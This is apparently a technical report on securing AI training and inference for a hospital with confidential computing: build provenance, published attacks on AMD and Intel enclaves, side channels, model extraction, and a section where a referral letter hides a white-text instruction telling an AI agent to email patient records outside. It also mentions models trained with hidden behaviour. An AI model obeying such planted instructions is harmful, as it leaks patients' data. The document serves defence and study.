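| The hospital checks the statement and puts the digest in its policy | A hospital administrator who enters another digest, or Google, which runs the identity pool |
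| The enclave attests itself and receives the data keys | An attacker who can forge quotes |
| The program checks the weights' hash as it loads them | Whoever trained the weights |

The provenance statement for the image contains, in simplified form:

```
Image:    sha256:APPROVED_DIGEST
Source:   meddev/icu-model, commit REVIEWED_COMMIT
Workflow: .github/workflows/build.yml, branch main
Builder:  GitHub-hosted machine
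```

The hospital checks each line of the statement. If the source line lists a different commit from the one the hospital reviewed, the review doesn't cover the code that was built. The hospital checks the builder line because the developer could otherwise build the code and generate the statement on its own machine, which would leave the hospital trusting the developer's word again.

The operator controls the disk, so if the program hashed the weights file and then read it again, the operator could swap the file in between. Tinfoil prevents this by including a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave's attestation. The enclave then checks each block as it reads it and refuses any that don't match. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint of a public model. The developer's model is secret, but the hospital can compare its fingerprint with the one in the evaluation report to confirm that it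 is using the model the partners tested.

### Exact digests or any signed image

Confidential Space lets the hospital approve images by digest or by signing key. If the hospital approves a key, it also approves every future version that the key's holder signs.

| Event | Policy names exact digests | Policy accepts the developer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a routine update | Rejects it until the hospital approves it | Accepts it |
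| The developer releases an urgent security fix | Rejects it until the hospital approves it | Accepts it |
| The developer signs a test version by mistake | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| A thief steals the signing key and signs his own code | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| The operator starts an old version with a known flaw | Rejects it if the hospital has removed its digest | Accepts it |

Exact digests add little work for a one-time training run. But if the developer updates a service weekly, the hospital would have to approve 52 digests a year and might start approving updates without reading them.

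The hospital can also require two signatures on the image, one from the developer and one from its own reviewer. The Google Cloud token lists the key behind each signature, so a policy can check for both. The reviewer signs each new version after examining it, so nobody has to edit the policy. A thief would need both keys to pass the check. But the reviewer's key becomes as sensitive as the policy itself, and the hospital has to keep it away from the developer. If the records are on Amazon's cloud, the hospital must choose between digests and signatures, because Google does not put both in one token for AWS.

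### Old images with valid signatures

An image keeps its valid signature, provenance statement and permanent log entry after someone finds a flaw in its code, so an administrator at the developer could start the outdated image and exploit the flaw to copy the records.

With exact digests, the hospital revokes an image by deleting its digest from the policy, provided that it remembers to. With signatures, it has three options, none of them entirely convenient:

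- It can add the bad digest to a list of exceptions in the policy. It has to do this for every flawed version, and missing one leaves the hole open.
- The developer can switch to a new signing key and sign the good versions again. Replacing the key in the policy then shuts out every older image at once.
- The hospital can run its own key server and require a recent approval, for example one that its reviewer signed within the past 30 days. Google's token does not record when anyone signed an image, so the key server would need that information from elsewhere.

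The operating system under the container can also be out of date. Requiring the STABLE attribute handles most such cases, and the token's `swversion` claim lets the hospital set its own minimum version. Google's documentation gives the claim's format as a four-digit year, a month and a counter, but its release notes call the August 2026 image 260701, with a two-digit year. The hospital should check a real token before writing a rule that compares versions.

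Models have the same problem. If the developer withdraws a model because it underestimates risk in some patients, its signature still passes verification. The hospital's serving policy should therefore require the hash of the current weights, so that an operator cannot quietly restore the old ones.

### Building and training inside an enclave

The hosted builder in the running example could insert malicious code and sign a false statement. Running the build in an enclave makes this much harder. Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, builds software in a confidential VM and writes a provenance statement in SLSA's format. It puts the statement's hash in the quote's REPORTDATA field, so the hardware's signature on the quote also covers the statement. The hospital checks the quote and compares a few hashes, which is much quicker than rebuilding the image.

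The hospital must then know that the build enclave itself runs trustworthy software, which is the same problem it had with the original code. Arko and Asad address this by making Kettle's own VM image reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from public source and confirm its measurement. One reproducible builder can then attest to the builds of many programs that are not reproducible.

The code being built is also a danger, because build scripts can run arbitrary commands. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues runs the build in a sandbox inside the enclave, separate from the program that records the hashes. Arko and Asad, who work for Kettle's developer, Confidential.ai, describe such a sandbox as a longer-term goal, so a malicious build script may be able to interfere with the record more easily in Kettle. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

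An enclave also helps if the developer wants to hide its source code. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the build enclave publishes

```
d = ( H(source), H(build settings), measurement of the finished program )
```

and the hardware signs the hash of d. The source stays private, and an outsider learns only that source with a certain hash produced a program with a certain measurement. The hospital still needs someone it trusts to read the source and confirm that it has that hash.

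Training can use the same construction. The training program would hash the dataset, the starting weights and the finished weights, and the enclave would sign the three hashes together with the program's measurement. In Confidential Space, the program could hash the whole record and request a token with that hash as its nonce. A SHA-256 hash takes 64 bytes in hexadecimal, which fits within Google's 88-byte limit for a nonce. The hospital could later prove which records went into the model, and the developer could prove that nobody had swapped the weights.

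Repeating the training is a poor way to check where a model's weights came from, because the result would almost certainly differ. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the calibration data for one small model, a far shorter calculation than training. None of the 186 entries matched the originals exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but compressing the model with the recomputed data changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights.

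Standards for training records are still immature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes trusted provenance for training as a future step. Sharif has proposed a format to the IETF for signing training data, weights and deployments, but it is an individual draft, not a standard.

### How many people sign

*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) scanned 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 224,639, about one commit in 26,000, had the type of signature that Sigstore uses. The paper warns that people who sign tend to be security-conscious or work on prominent projects, so the figures are weak evidence about typical developers. Signing a commit also differs from signing a release, and Sigstore is much newer than the established methods.

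Few direct counts exist for models. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue, but OpenSSF notes that the public hubs don't show whether an uploaded model is the one its creator meant to release. This and the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined suggest that the hospital should expect no usable provenance for most models it downloads.

### What provenance cannot show about a model

Even a complete and accurate provenance record cannot establish that a model is safe. The record traces the model to a dataset that may be too large for anyone to read, whereas a program can be traced to source code that a reviewer can read.

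If someone at the hospital changes the labels on 300 patients before the hospital hashes and signs the dataset, every later check will pass, and the record will correctly show that the model learned from that dataset. The hospital would have to find the error by examining the data. It could then use the record to identify every model trained on the bad version.

A developer could also deliberately train a hidden behaviour into the model. SLSA explicitly does not address producers who intend to release malicious software, and Arko and Asad make the same exception for Kettle. Attackers can also craft full-precision weights that behave well in tests but misbehave once someone compresses them. Liu and Tsai's method would not catch this, because the compression is done correctly and anyone who repeats it gets the same bad file. The hospital should therefore test the compressed file that will serve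 its patients and approve that file's hash.

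## How have enclaves been broken?

Every check described so far assumes that the chip keeps the host out of the confidential VM and that only the chip can sign with its attestation key. Since September 2025, researchers have broken both assumptions on AMD's and Intel's server processors. The attacks below are laboratory demonstrations, but several teams have published their code.

Some attacks need only software access, meaning control of the server's hypervisor and sometimes of the firmware that boots it. Others also need someone to open the server and fit a small circuit board next to the memory. In the running example, the cloud company has both kinds of access, while the developer, who runs a VM in its own cloud project, has neither. These attacks therefore weaken the hospital's protection from the cloud company and from anyone who takes over one of its servers.

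### Attacks through the hypervisor and firmware

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks the start-up of AMD servers, when a small security processor inside the chip fills SEV-SNP's table of page owners with safe values. The server's boot firmware (UEFI or BIOS) configures part of the internal network that carries these writes to main memory. AMD does not trust this firmware, so its threat model includes attackers who replace it.

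The researchers altered the firmware to keep the network's settings unlocked, then diverted the security processor's writes. Start-up finished without an error, but the table still held the hypervisor's values. The hypervisor could then read and change a victim VM's memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker does not need physical access.

Schlüter and colleagues tested one server with a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older chips. They did not test a rented cloud machine because cloud companies restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine. An ordinary cloud customer therefore could not easily mount this attack, but the cloud company could.

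The researchers told AMD in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released fixed firmware for its main server chips between November 26 and December 15, 2025, and published the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 in April 2026. AMD rates it 5.9 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that reads a VM's memory. AMD also says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", yet its list of fixes includes three older series.

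Researchers at ETH Zurich, several of them from the same team, have broken SEV-SNP in four related ways:

- **RMPocalypse.** Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, corrupted the ownership table during start-up. They switched production VMs into debug mode and faked attestation. The flaw affects every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP.
- **BreakFAST.** Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, moved the addresses of devices inside the chip, which tricked the security processor into writing the attacker's values. They also forged attestation and enabled debug mode.
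- **Staleus.** Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, made the security processor and the main processor see different versions of the same memory. They could then read and write inside a VM that had passed attestation.
- **Mior.** XCA's *Mior* (2026), on the ETH Zurich researchers' website, describes how they diverted the security processor's traffic to a device that they controlled. They could read and modify a VM's memory or forge its attestation report.

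For Mior, the device was a graphics card that returned the values the security processor expected to read back. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack on a VM's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's reports described the harmless image. They call the attack software-only, but it requires a server with a suitable device, which most servers that train models have.

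Mior worked on firmware both with and without the fix for Fabricked. AMD's SEV firmware that fixes Mior is dated August 12, 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December, a month after the attack became public. A hospital that requires the latest firmware is protected against the flaws AMD has fixed so far, but this record gives it little reason to think there are no others.

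*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two further attacks that don't tamper with the ownership table. The attacker runs a thread on the same processor core as a VM and changes the VM's stack pointer, which holds the location of a running program's working data. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers recovered a private RSA key from one faulty signature, got past password prompts, and ran their own code in the VM's kernel. AMD rated the flaw's severity 4.6 and released microcode (low-level updates for the processor) in July and October 2025. One of the researchers advises operators to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core, for VMs with high integrity requirements.

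Skyfall reads data that the processor leaves in its cache when the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start. *SKYFALL* gives its identifier as CVE-2026-40671. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could step through an unmodified VM instead. The Hacker News reports that AMD dated its microcode fix August 12, 2026, and planned platform firmware for November.

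In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. Their software-only attack worked on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In 2021, AMD had disclosed one of the flaws they needed, without technical details. They loaded outdated firmware that still had the flaw, ran their own code on the security processor, and then found that AMD had protected the chip's secret fuses against reading but not properly against writing. AMD acknowledged the first step and published a security brief after an embargo ended on May 12, 2026.

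Nearly all these attacks hit AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's design is stronger. Schlüter and colleagues first looked at both companies but gave up on Intel because its check of the internal network is proprietary and undocumented. Software attacks on Intel TDX also exist. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that in 2024 another ETH Zurich attack, Heckler, used malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and handle an event) against both companies' confidential VMs. In February 2026 OpenNET, a Russian-language technology site, reported a TDX flaw that an administrator could exploit by starting a live migration, which moves a running VM to another server.

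Side channels leak information without breaking the isolation. The host cannot read the VM's memory, but it can observe signals such as timing and patterns of memory use. *TDXRay* (2026) examines which signals remain visible under Intel TDX, for uses from medical analytics to AI inference, and points out that most deployments exclude them from the threat model and leave application developers to deal with them. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), finds no new vulnerability in its products and recommends algorithms whose running time does not depend on the secret. AMD's *SNPeek* likewise describes the side channels in a study of SEV-SNP as already known. AMD's advice on algorithms is easier to follow in encryption code, which is small and written by specialists, than in AI software, where a tokenizer, for example, looks up pieces of the doctor's prompt in a table. GPUs also leak information,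 as the timing of transfers to the H100 showed.

### Attacks on the memory modules

These attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and can record or change the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the encryption has two weaknesses.

The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a location can hold only a 0 or a 1, an attacker who has seen both ciphertexts can tell from then on which value it holds. The memory also lacks freshness, meaning the processor cannot tell whether a ciphertext is the latest version, and old ciphertexts still decrypt normally.

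Battering RAM, which researchers from KU Leuven and other universities disclosed in September 2025, exploits the lack of freshness in memory encryption. The attack uses an interposer that costs under $50, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). The researchers copied ciphertext from a victim's SGX enclave into an enclave they controlled, which let them read the plaintext. On SEV-SNP, they recorded an honest VM's encrypted measurement and replayed it while a malicious VM was starting, so the security processor attested the malicious VM as genuine.

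WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers used the repeated ciphertexts to build a dictionary that translates them back into data. Keysight puts the cost of the attack at about $1,000. Both attacks worked on older DDR4 memory, and Keysight wrote on October 22, 2025, that they did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel TDX.

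Six days later, the WireTap researchers published *TEE.fail*, which extends the method to DDR5 using an interposer made from off-the-shelf electronics. They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with AMD's extra defence of hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor. In some cases these included secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's service rated as trusted. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. The equipment could watch only one memory channel at a time, so the researchers changed the host's operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. The attacker therefore needs software control of the server as well as access to its hardware.

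DDRop, from September 2026, uses an interposer to make the memory module discard a write without notifying the processor, which later reads the old value as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that someone can install the interposer in minutes and that it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts the cost at under $200.

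On Intel TDX, the researchers read a victim VM's memory, put the VM into debug mode, and then restored the original data so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also overwrote a VM's launch measurement, so that an attacker's VM could pass for an approved one. They showed the memory reading and the debug switch only in TDX's default integrity mode. The effect on SEV-SNP was smaller.

The table sorts the attacks by the access they need.

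| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Debug mode on production VMs, forged reports |
| BreakFAST | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Debug mode, forged reports |
| Staleus | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Reading and writing in an attested VM |
| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and a thread on the VM's core | A private key, code running in the VM's kernel |
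| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Register contents and a disk key from a prepared test VM |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reading and writing VM memory, forged reports |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a GPU | Reading and writing VM memory, forged reports |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Host software and the chip that stores the firmware | The root secret behind the attestation keys |
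| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer, under $50 | SGX data, forged SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer, about $1,000 | A dictionary for decoding SGX data |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Host software and a cheap interposer | Cryptographic keys, some of them attestation keys |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Host software and an interposer, under $200 | Control of TDX VMs, forged TDX reports |

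Whether a fix exists depends mostly on the access an attack requires. AMD has released or scheduled firmware fixes for Fabricked, StackWarp, Mior and Skyfall. It plans none for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it also plans none for an attack that appears to be Battering RAM, since the document credits researchers from the same universities. For DDRop, the researchers say a simple software patch is not feasible.

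The hospital's access policy in Confidential Space requires Intel TDX, so the AMD attacks do not affect its training job. TEE.fail and DDRop do.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than leaked memory

An attacker must control the machine a VM runs on to read its memory and get its secrets. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker can carry out the diversion attack described earlier from a different machine.

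Suppose the hospital runs its own key server, and a thief buys a second-hand server, extracts its attestation key, and intercepts the hospital's connection. His forged quote passes every check, so the hospital encrypts the key to its records with his public key. He can then decrypt the records on an ordinary computer. The hospital has never used the second-hand server, and the cloud company may have done nothing wrong.

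A stolen key also does harm for longer than a memory leak. The key works until the chipmaker revokes it or verifiers stop accepting it, and neither will happen if nobody notices the theft.

**How AMD limits the damage.** AMD ties each chip's attestation key to its firmware version, so that a key stolen through an old flaw doesn't work for newer firmware. Shen and Qin explain the method. The chip holds a root secret R and derives a seed for version v by hashing R repeatedly:

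```
seed(v) = H(H(... H(R) ...))      with 255 − v applications of H
```

The chip makes its signing key from this seed. Suppose a thief exploits version 4 and steals seed(4). To get seed(5), he would have to reverse a hash, which nobody knows how to do. If the hospital then accepts only version 5 or later, his key is useless against it. In the other direction, anyone with seed(5) can compute seed(4) with one hash, and AMD intends this, so that an updated machine can still sign for an older version. (Real chips repeat the scheme for three layers of firmware, each with its own version number.)

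Shen and Qin extracted R, the value the whole scheme depends on, from EPYC Milan chips. With R, they can compute the seed for every firmware version and sign reports that claim any firmware. Requiring a minimum version doesn't help against such a report, so a customer who wants to be safe has to refuse the whole Milan generation.

TEE.fail causes a similar problem on Intel machines, but in a different way. Some of the stolen keys came from fully updated machines, so a verifier that requires the status "UpToDate" will accept quotes signed with them.

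### How TEE.fail reaches NVIDIA's GPUs

SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use attestation keys stolen with TEE.fail to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing too. They don't need to break the GPU. The GPU's report doesn't measure the driver in the VM, so the hospital can check the driver only through the VM's quote.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can take advantage of this as follows:

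1. He connects a genuine H100 to a VM that has no memory protection and runs an altered driver.
2. The GPU signs a correct report about itself.
3. He forges a quote that describes the approved confidential VM with the approved driver.
4. The hospital's key server finds both signatures valid and releases the key.
5. The VM decrypts the records in ordinary memory, where the attacker reads them before they reach the GPU.

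The H100's memory protection keeps working during the attack, and NVIDIA's keys stay secret. The attack succeeds because the evidence for the GPU is only as trustworthy as the evidence for the accompanying VM, so a newer GPU doesn't solve the problem while the server's processor remains vulnerable.

### What a firmware update repairs

AMD's advisory on Fabricked lists the minimum SNP firmware versions that customers should require in an attestation report. These are version 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. On the 7003 series, customers also have to check a separate field that records the mitigation. A customer who makes these checks doesn't have to rely on the cloud company's word that it has installed the update.

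Requiring a minimum firmware version works well against flaws like Fabricked, as long as the chip's root secret is safe. The attacker can forge the measurement in a report, but the security processor still signs the report with the key for the old firmware, so the verifier can reject it.

However, a version number in a report describes one machine at one time. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found a weakness that let a cloud company convince an outsider that a VM was on a secure, updated machine when it wasn't. It proposed small design changes that would let outsiders detect when a VM has moved to a vulnerable machine. Updates also take time because AMD sends the firmware to server makers, who build it into their own updates, which the cloud company then installs. The hospital cannot speed this up, but it can refuse to use the machines in the meantime.

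An update doesn't make earlier quotes trustworthy. If a malicious host used Fabricked to forge a VM's quote, and the hospital released its records to that VM in October 2025, the host still has them. The hospital can encrypt its records with a new key and require the new firmware for the next job, but this protects only data that nobody has copied yet.

Old quotes kept as evidence, such as a signed bundle showing which model rated a patient's risk as low, also lose value if a flaw is later found in the signing machine's firmware. A forged quote from that machine would look identical to an honest one. Even quotes signed before researchers found the flaw are in doubt, because someone else may have found it earlier.

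A thief who has the seed for an old version can also keep signing new reports that look old, since the report contains no date certified by the hardware. The hospital can prevent backdating by putting a hash of each quote in a public log as soon as the quote arrives. The log then proves that the quote existed on that day, but not that the machine was secure.

### The argument over physical access

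Intel and AMD don't deny that the physical attacks work, but SC Media reports that both told the DDRop researchers the attack is outside their threat models because it requires physical access. The chipmakers also deliberately left out the freshness guarantee so that they could cover the large memory of a cloud server.

Critics reply that the cloud company already has physical access. KU Leuven (2025) says that data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance could provide access to the motherboard, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A customer who reads the Confidential Computing Consortium's broader account of which attackers enclaves resist, but not the table of exclusions in AMD's technical paper, will expect more protection than the chip provides.

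Enclaves on today's servers are worth using, although critics are right that they can't keep out a determined cloud company. Without an enclave, one administrator with a remote login could copy the memory of thousands of VMs. With an enclave and current firmware, and barring undiscovered flaws, someone has to go to a particular server with an interposer, which is slower, riskier, and harder to keep secret within a company. Key theft weakens this defence considerably, because a key stolen in one visit to one server can be used against customers of other servers.

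Cloud companies and customers have several ways to narrow the gap.

Data-centre controls such as locked racks, cameras and rules against working on a server alone make it hard for a lone technician to fit an interposer. They are less effective against DDRop, which takes minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory, than against the bulky equipment that came before it. The cloud company runs these controls, so they can't protect the hospital from the company itself or from a government that can compel it. They also don't protect against a key stolen from a server in somebody's garage.

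**Allowlists of known machines.** An AMD report identifies the chip that signed it, and an Intel quote leads back to a certificate for one processor, so the hospital could accept only chips on a list of the cloud company's machines. A key from a second-hand server would then fail, and the thief would have to tamper with a listed server inside a guarded building. This is probably the most useful measure, because it removes the worst consequence of key theft. The cloud company would have to publish the list and update it whenever it replaces a server, and the hospital would have to see the original quote. Confidential Space doesn't pass the quote on when Google is the verifier, so Google would have to apply the list.

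An allowlist still doesn't help if the company tampers with its own listed machines, or if an insider steals a key from one of them.

**Requiring a minimum firmware version** stops the software attacks that AMD has fixed, but it doesn't stop interposer attacks, which no firmware version fixes.

**Proof of location.** A quote doesn't show where the machine is, but a customer could in principle estimate its distance by timing its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the question must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The machine also needs time to sign, which makes the estimate looser. The hospital could use this to check that whoever answered is in roughly the right region, which may help with laws about where patient records can go. But a thief with a stolen key can rent a computer near the data centre and answer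 from there. Timing also can't distinguish a server in a locked rack from one on a workbench next door, or show whether someone has opened the server.

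## Which threats remain when the enclave works as designed?

The records can still leak, a customer can still copy the model, and the service can still go down even if nobody has broken the processors, every attestation quote is accurate, and the hospital has traced the training image back to source code that its own reviewer read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, gives two reasons. An enclave protects data only while the data is inside it, and it runs a flawed or malicious program exactly as it runs a good one.

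### Approved code that leaks

Every useful program has to send some data out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant bot in an AWS Nitro Enclave and confirms by attestation that it is the exact image he chose. The bot relies on Anthropic's Claude and sends it prompts. Amazon can't read the user's data, but Anthropic can, even though the enclave is working as designed.

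Data can similarly leave the hospital's training program through outputs such as its logs, saved copies of the weights and evaluation scores. A malicious programmer could hide records in the weights, as described earlier, or a careless one could print a patient's name in an error message.

The best evidence on carelessness comes from WhatsApp's enclave system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit before launch that found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Two of the findings concerned data that the system loaded but did not measure:

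- The system read a file of environment variables after it had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux programs load an extra library, and used it to log every message.
- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. A malicious hypervisor could have listed fake devices with access to the VM's private memory.

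Attestation would still have passed in both cases. Meta now rejects dangerous variables, and its boot loader checks signatures on the tables. It fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones, giving its reasons for each.

The host can also attack a program in the enclave by posing as a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the enclave contains clients that look up network addresses, open TLS connections and contact the key service, and that a bug in how any of them reads a reply could give the host access to the enclave.

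The hospital's reviewer should therefore read the program's code and list everything that enters and leaves the program. Trail of Bits also recommends negative testing, which means giving a system hostile input and confirming that the system rejects it. The firm believes this would have caught many of the WhatsApp issues. Allowing the training program to release only encrypted weights and a fixed-size score table would also give a bug fewer ways to expose a record.

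### Poisoned and skewed data

Google Cloud's threat model includes partners who upload malformed or skewed data. Skewed data is harder to catch because the program may process it correctly and still reveal someone's secret.

Suppose two hospitals let an enclave count the patients who appear on both of their lists. The second hospital wants to know whether a certain politician was a patient at the first. It uploads a list with his name and 99 invented ones, to pass a minimum-size check. If the count is 1, he was a patient. The second hospital learns this even though the enclave has kept both lists secret and released only the count, as the hospitals agreed.

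Differential privacy, which Google Cloud recommends against such attacks, has a precise definition. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

```
Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]
```

One person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a count, the program can achieve this by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. The table shows how much protection this gives if the second hospital initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the politician was a patient.

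| ε | How sure the second hospital can become | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

At ε = 1, the average error of 1 hardly matters in a count of 3,000. But the ε values add up over repeated questions, and ten questions at ε = 1 give only the protection in the last row. The program therefore needs a limit on the total ε, after which it stops answering. The operator could reset a total kept in the VM by restarting the VM or restoring an old disk, so the hospital should keep it somewhere the operator can't reset, such as its own key server.

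Training can also use differential privacy. The usual method limits how far any single record can move the weights and adds noise at each step. This reduces accuracy, especially for rare conditions, where the model has few patients to learn from.

Differential privacy does little to keep the model correct. Its guarantee weakens as the number of altered records grows, so for a group of 300 patients the factor becomes e^(300ε), which is no protection at any practical ε. If an employee flips the labels of 300 patients, the model will probably learn the wrong pattern despite the noise. It would be better for the partners to test the model on records from a source they both trust. They could also train it with and without each contributor's data, and investigate any contributor whose data makes it worse.

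### What the answers give away

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that protecting a model's weights also requires defences against people who try to extract them from the deployed service. A small model shows how extraction works. Suppose it predicts the risk p of intensive care from 20 measurements:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + w20·x20
```

A user who sets every measurement to zero learns the constant b. Setting one measurement at a time to 1 then reveals each weight, so 21 questions are enough to copy the model exactly, even though the enclave protects the weights from the cloud company.

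A model with 8 billion weights is harder to copy. But a customer can collect a large number of its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them well enough to replace the product. The developer can slow this by limiting how many questions each doctor may ask. Limits don't protect the small model, because a doctor might normally ask 21 questions in a morning. For that model, the developer has to reveal less in each answer, for instance by returning "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a probability with eight decimal places.

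Answers can also expose the patients. Models tend to give more confident predictions for records they trained on. In an attack called membership inference, someone who knows a patient's details could compare the model's score for that patient with its scores for similar invented patients. An unusually confident score suggests that the patient was in the training data, and so that the hospital treated them. A language model may even complete a memorised record if a user types the beginning of it.

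Differential privacy in training limits both leaks, because the model would have given nearly the same answers if that patient's records had been left out. The hospital can also test for memorisation by adding a few invented patient records to the training data and trying to extract them from the finished model. If an invented record comes out, real ones might too.

### Prompt injection with valid credentials

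Suppose the hospital now runs an AI agent in the enclave to read referral letters, look up patients and email doctors. An attacker sends a letter containing an instruction in white text to email the last 50 patient records to an outside address. The agent may follow it, and every check will pass, because the quote is genuine, the code is approved and the credential is valid.

According to Forough and colleagues, the code in ordinary software decides what happens and is separate from the data. In an agent, the model decides after reading the data, so whoever writes the data can influence the decision. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single malicious email make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. An enclave would not have stopped it, since the data left through the assistant's own actions.

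Attesting the agent's tools doesn't solve this either. It can confirm which program sent a reply, but not that the reply is truthful or harmless. If the agent passes part of a job to a second agent, attestation can identify the code at each step, but Forough and colleagues know of no standard way to prove that the final action stayed within what the user originally authorised.

The most dependable control is a gateway between the agent and its tools, a small conventional program with fixed rules that no letter can change. For each referral, the gateway could issue a credential that opens one patient's record for ten minutes. It could allow email only to the hospital's own addresses and ask a person to approve anything else. This applies zero trust to each task, since the agent's identity alone no longer gives it access to everything. If the gateway also runs in an enclave, the cloud company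 can still stop it but can't rewrite its rules without changing the enclave's measurement.

The gateway can't check the agent's judgement. A letter could still lead the agent to describe a sick patient as low-risk, so a doctor has to read the letter before relying on the summary.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

When a doctor chats with the model, the enclave usually streams the answer a few letters at a time. TLS hides the text but not its length:

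```
size of encrypted message = size of text + constant
```

If the enclave streams "The patient probably has sepsis" word by word, an eavesdropper sees five messages whose sizes reveal word lengths of 3, 7, 8, 3 and 6. The cloud company or anyone on the doctor's wireless network could observe these messages. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

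In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and trained three kinds of classifier to find the money-laundering questions, holding out 20 of the versions for testing.

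The paper scores its classifiers on a scale where 100% means perfect separation. The text reports classifier scores above 98% against 17 models, but the table shows only 12, with a thirteenth at exactly 98.0%. Google's and Amazon's models were harder to attack, with scores of 71 to 84%.

The study's most alarming claim should be read cautiously, as McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise. They project that if one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. But a classifier that raises no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 11,716. At that rate, even a classifier that found 20% of the target conversations would raise 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, so only 7% of its alarms would be right.

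They also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was especially hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages, which doubles or triples the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For most of the other models they tried, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined, and others never answered. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably made their attack impractical for now.

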